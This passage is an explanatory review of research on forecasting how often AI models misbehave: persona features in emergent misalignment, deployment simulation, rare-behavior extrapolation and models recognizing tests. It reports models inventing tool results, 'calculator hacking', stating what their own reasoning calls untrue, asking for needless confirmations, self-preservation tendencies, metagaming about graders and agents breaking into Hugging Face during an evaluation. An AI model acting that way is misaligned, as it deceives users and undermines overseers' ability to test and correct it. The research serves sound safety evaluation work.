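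Wang's team found more direct support by comparing GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They broke the activations down into about 2.1 million features, each a direction that is active on a particular kind of text. A few features had become more active in the misaligned models, and one of these, which the team named the "toxic persona", had the strongest influence on misbehavior. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misbehavior. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad advice wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

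Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched one million web documents from a pretraining collection for the origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual features in four open models raised the rate of misaligned answers to up to 62%.

Two further results from OpenAI fit this account. Reinforcement learning gives a model only a single number for each answer, far less information than a written example, yet rewarding bad advice was enough to produce broad misalignment. The unwanted character must therefore be easy to induce. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code, so the character is easy to undo as well.

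The persona account has done less well at forecasting. If training simply selected a character, teaching a model to cooperate through examples should have much the same side effects as teaching it through rewards. In Hunter's experiments, the side effects of the two methods correlated at only 0.42. Characters drawn from human writing should also have human combinations of traits, but forecasts based on human psychology predicted spillover only weakly, and were wrong for cooperation. Claude's forecasts were no better when it was told to reason from the persona theory than when it was given no theory. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the account is directionally correct but far from exhaustive. Zhang's team similarly argues that talk of personas may describe a high-level correlation without explaining the mechanism.

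The account can also explain many outcomes after the fact. A model that claims to be sentient and then resists being shut down resembles a familiar science fiction character, so the link is easy to explain. But if some character fits any combination of traits, predicting a model's behavior requires knowing in advance which character the data will select. The experiments on career advice suggest that this can depend on the examples in ways a human reader doesn't notice.

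### What could play the part of the line

A developer can predict a new model's accuracy from a line fitted to earlier models. The closest equivalent for behavior relies on training having similar side effects across models. A developer could fine-tune a small model on the data planned for a large one, score every trait it cares about, and assume that the large model will change in the same way. The evidence for this covers models of 9 and 120 billion parameters from two developers. This method would rank two side effects correctly about three times in four, which is accurate enough to decide which tests to run first but not to skip any. Using system prompts instead of fine-tuning would take even less compute, but it is less reliable.

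Zhang's relation between training loss and general misconduct is closer to a literal line, with performance on the narrow task on one axis and conduct outside it on the other. It may help a developer estimate how much more misconduct will result from further training on a given dataset. But each dataset would need its own curve, and someone has to measure the misconduct before the curve can be extrapolated.

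The rule that side effects are about a quarter the size of the intended change implies that a change of two standard deviations in the trained trait would change other traits by about half a standard deviation on average. Such averages are least helpful for the exceptional pairs, such as sentience claims and self-preservation, which a safety team would most want to know about.

The other regularities are also weakest for self-preservation. It is almost unrelated to Petrova and Burden's general factor, belongs to none of Hunter's three factors, and changed in ways that human psychology did not predict. In Hunter's study, training for benign traits raised self-preservation more often than it raised any other concerning trait. To track self-preservation, a developer would have to test for it again after every round of fine-tuning, as Hunter and colleagues recommend for safety tests in general.

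## Can a developer forecast before release how often a model will misbehave?

A developer can forecast how often a finished model will misbehave by running it on conversations that users had with its predecessor and counting the cases of misbehavior. The developer then doesn't have to infer the model's behavior from its training or from other models. OpenAI has tested this method on its GPT-5 series by comparing the forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

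### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. In each, choose one of the user's messages and delete everything after it. What remains is the prefix.
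2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Freeze a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior and use it to count the misbehaving replies. Their share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the two shares.

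For example, if the graders flag 40 of 200,000 simulated replies for lying about tools, the forecast is 20 such replies per 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4, the study forecast 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

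The graders were language models too, and they make mistakes. A grader that misses half the cases of misbehavior would halve both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two could still match. The comparison therefore tests whether simulation predicts what the graders will find, but it doesn't measure how much misbehavior there really is.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) pooled its GPT-5.4 forecasts with retrospective ones for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates. The correlation between them was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.67.

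The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
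| Stating as true what its reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result, a correct forecast of a threefold increase. The last row shows its worst, a 21-fold underestimate of the rate of a behavior the team calls "calculator hacking".

A correlation of 0.91 is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some of these behaviors are more than a hundred times as common as others, and a forecaster who knows only which ones are common will get a high correlation. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulated forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates.

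Predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common is a better test. OpenAI's usual pre-release test consists of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The team compared this test with simulation on disallowed content across three releases, counting only the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe reply, so the test could not show any change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

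### No overall gain over assuming that nothing changes

Before seeing the outcomes for GPT-5.4, the team registered a harder test: simulation had to beat the assumption that every rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast p by

loss = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))/N

where N is the number of real turns and K the number that the graders flagged. The loss is small when the forecast made the observed count likely. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the test gave no support to the claim that simulation is better (p = 0.66). Its gain on lying about tools was smaller than its combined losses on calculator hacking and on false statements that the model's own reasoning called untrue.

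Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did well on large changes, which matter most for a release decision. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, there were 8 in which its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. In the other nine categories, it was closer in only 3. But a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change, and the old rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of the first 11 categories.

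A developer needs to know whether a large forecast change will come true. For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted that the rates of eight categories of misbehavior would differ from GPT-5.2's real rates by at least a factor of 1.5. Five of the rates moved in the predicted direction and three moved in the opposite direction. One of those three was calculator hacking, which became more common although simulation had predicted it would become much rarer.

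Only the team's first forecasts, registered on March 6, 2026, came before GPT-5.4's release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It then found two mistakes in the comparison figures, and correcting them made simulation look worse. The p-value for simulation's advantage over difficult prompts was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The team doesn't treat the last figure as confirmation because it had seen the outcomes by then.

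### An unfaithful copy or changed conversations?

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users talk to the new model differently than they did to the old one. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations separates these two causes.

Suppose a behavior occurs at a rate of 30 per 100,000 in real use. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations gives a rate of 10, and replaying it on GPT-5.2's conversations gives 8. The rates of 30 and 10 come from the same model and conversations, so the factor of 3 between them must come from the environment. The factor of 1.25 between 10 and 8 comes from the change in conversations. Together, the two errors make the forecast of 8 too low by a factor of 3.75. If they had opposite directions, they would partly cancel.

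For GPT-5.4, differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, and says it has since fixed this. OpenAI considers the result good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change.

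OpenAI's later reports support this in part. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.2 from the environment alone. OpenAI forecast that the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would produce disallowed content at about the same overall rate as GPT-5.5, with sexual content up by 40% and bad replies about mental health down by about 40%. It estimated these changes by comparing two simulations, so that errors common to both would cancel. But improving the method can make it harder to keep a record of its accuracy. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since the previous release that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use.

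In a typical category, real weekly rates also varied more during a single model's deployment than the average rate changed from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. Sampling only the most recent conversations might improve forecasts, although the study sampled from longer periods.

The third step of the method, the search for new misbehavior, has had one success, with a fairly common behavior examined in hindsight. The audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. If the audit finds any behavior with at least ten cases in the sample, as the team assumed, this result rules out only new behaviors more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 turns, or about 20 expected cases in 700,000 turns.

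### Simulation with public conversations

Because outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, the OpenAI team repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. WildChat replays correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, above chance but well below the accuracy with private data on large changes.

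*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) makes the same comparison for five models and 19 categories. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 and a slope of 1.2, so the forecasts were roughly proportional to the real rates. But for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few such conversations.

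Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their WildChat replies. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, a tool that stages high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973. This is surprising because WildChat conversations are mostly short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary conduct predicts high-stakes conduct, which would be the closest result yet to accuracy on the line, or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as hallucination and excessive compliance.

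### Behaviors too rare to count

Counting stops working when a behavior is so rare that the sample contains no example of it. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its own experiments could measure at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a model's reply to it shows the behavior in question. This is a finer measure than whether a single reply was bad, because a model's replies to the same query vary. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time in a small test but still have a one in 1,000 chance of answering it.

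In a larger sample, the highest elicitation probability will usually be larger too, since there are more chances to draw an unusual query. The method estimates how fast it grows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of queries that score at least as high.
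3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, through these ten points. The slope a is negative, since few queries have high scores.
4. To forecast the highest score among n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability that the top 1/n of n queries reach. Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in 1,000, and the top 0.1% of at least one in 100. As a power of ten, p has gone from −3 to −2, so the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. At 10,000 queries it will be −1.33, a probability of about 4.6%, and at 100,000 it will be −0.89, or about 13%. A query that gets a dangerous answer one time in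 eight would therefore probably turn up in use, although no query in the test had a probability above about one in 100.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the line is nearly straight at the top end. The team assumes that the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, and supports this assumption with an analogy to training and with the measured fit.

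A deployment can also be risky when no single query is. The probability of at least one bad reply to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

so if 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, the probability that at least one occurs is about 63%.

The researchers tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries that tried to get harmful information out of a Claude model. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against samples of up to 90,000. Forecasts came within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all test sizes. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and the new method made them in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that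 fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

Some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was less than two percentage points. A second experiment used 100,000 instructions to make a model act as various kinds of assistant, and multiple-choice questions to test for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts to copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average, though choosing an option on a test is only weak evidence that a model would take the action.

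*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates small elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. It alters a model's internal activations to make it unsafe, samples from the unsafe version, and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer in 40% of attempts, and these answers are on average one ten-thousandth as likely from the original model. The original's harmful rate is then 0.4 × 1/10,000, or 4 in 100,000, and a few hundred samples can be enough to estimate it. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could oversample conversations in which misconduct is likely and apply a similar correction.

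### Resemblance instead of extrapolation

Both methods test a model on inputs very close to those it will meet after release. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Their forecast extends to many more queries but not to different kinds, and their "deployment" was a larger sample from the same query generator. They leave attackers who adjust their queries to a model's weaknesses for later work.

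OpenAI's study contains a comparison between this approach and the one that accuracy on the line suggests. To turn results on difficult prompts into forecasts of real rates, the team fitted a line for each category across GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(rate in use) = α × log(rate on difficult prompts) + β

OpenAI then applied the line to GPT-5.4, much as one would predict accuracy on new pictures from accuracy on old ones. The line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for non-violent wrongdoing, because GPT-5.4 had given no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts in that category. The real rate was 11.4, and simulation had forecast 12.0. Simulation was closer in six of nine categories. Three models are very few for fitting a line, so the result doesn't prove that a line between tests and use can't exist. But the ImageNet line was fitted to hundreds of models, and no developer releases models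 fast enough to have that many.

Accuracy also fell as the replayed conversations became less like the real ones, from recent private logs to public chats two or three years old, and it was far worse for the agent-related behaviors that WildChat hardly covers. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against taking their results as evidence that forecasts will stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do. Users will ask a new model to do things its predecessor couldn't, and old conversations don't contain those requests.

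### Tests that models recognize

How closely tests resemble real use also matters because many models can tell the two apart, so the shift between them depends on the model. The OpenAI team measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. A second copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. Monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its behavior.

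| What GPT-5.2 was given | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0.000% | 1.46% |

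The second copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It sometimes mistook real conversations for tests when users were trying out the model or asking for homework help.

In the worst case, a model misbehaves only in conversations it takes to be real. If it misbehaved in 20 of every 100,000 such conversations, the rates in the first column would imply about 18.9 cases per 100,000 conversations in real use, 19.0 in simulation, and fewer than one in reward-hacking tests. The first column measures what GPT-5.2 could tell when asked, not what it noticed unprompted or acted on. The simulation also replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, where only the environment could reveal that they were simulated.

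Other models are less certain but still good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The four open models rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one about 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The leading commercial models also scored well above chance.

A model can become more aware of being tested without any alignment training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed o3, a reasoning model, through a phase of training aimed only at capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a test that tempts a model to give a safety board false answers, reasoning about oversight increased, but the rate of misconduct ended about where it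 began. In a test about falsifying logs, later training cut metagaming (reasoning about being tested or overseen) from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model became more honest or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

Making tests more like real use can't remove every cue that a model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates test awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from test awareness caused by the task itself. Many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details are. Deployment simulation avoids this problem only by leaving out such tasks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026)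 therefore proposes keeping the results of tests that models recognize but narrowing the claims developers base on them.

### The same model in a different product

Even an undetected test of a model covers only part of what users will meet. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behavior of a deployed system as

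B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is everything built around it (instructions, memory, tools and the user interface), and C is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. Their example is two medical assistants that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The assistants behave differently, but any test of the model alone gives both the same score. So the score can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or don't matter.

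Two studies support the argument. In the first, trained coders examined 16 widely used benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model helps users check its answers. In the second, three models each worked under four sets of instructions, and coders rated how well the 180 transcripts supported checking, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions designed to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. The effect of the instructions thus depends on the model, so a developer can't measure the two separately and add the results.

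Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude only that tests of the model alone are not enough, a narrower claim than their title may suggest. They accept that such tests are cheap and easy to compare across developers. To the objection that companies already monitor their deployed systems directly, they reply that figures such as clicks and completed tasks measure whether a system serves the company, not whether users can check what it tells them.

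Deployment simulation answers much of this argument because it copies S as closely as it can and samples C from real conversations. But it grades only one reply at a time. Users react to what a model says, and a model that makes a small false claim may go on to defend it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates, but those estimates were for ordinary chat.

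### Agents on long tasks

Forecasting is hardest for agents, because a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and what each tool returns depends on files, networks and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

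The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

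This is encouraging, but realism is harder to maintain as tasks get longer. If 99% of a simulated tool's responses were realistic, only about 13% of tasks with 200 calls would be realistic throughout. The original conversation also becomes a less useful guide when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is most likely where the new model's abilities have improved most.

Agents surprised their developers in 2026. The best-known case came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, dated days earlier, had reported that its newest models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, but that the absolute rates were low. The card correctly identified the kind of misconduct to worry about, but it did not forecast such an attack, because a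 low rate in ordinary coding work is weak evidence of how large numbers of agents with attack tools and a difficult goal will behave. Replaying logs of employees' past tasks would probably not have helped, because those logs would contain almost nothing similar.

OpenAI has since used simulation for its next flagship. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated Codex tasks. Within a week of publication, OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The company also monitors all of Astra's tool use after release, which provides real rates for checking the next forecast.
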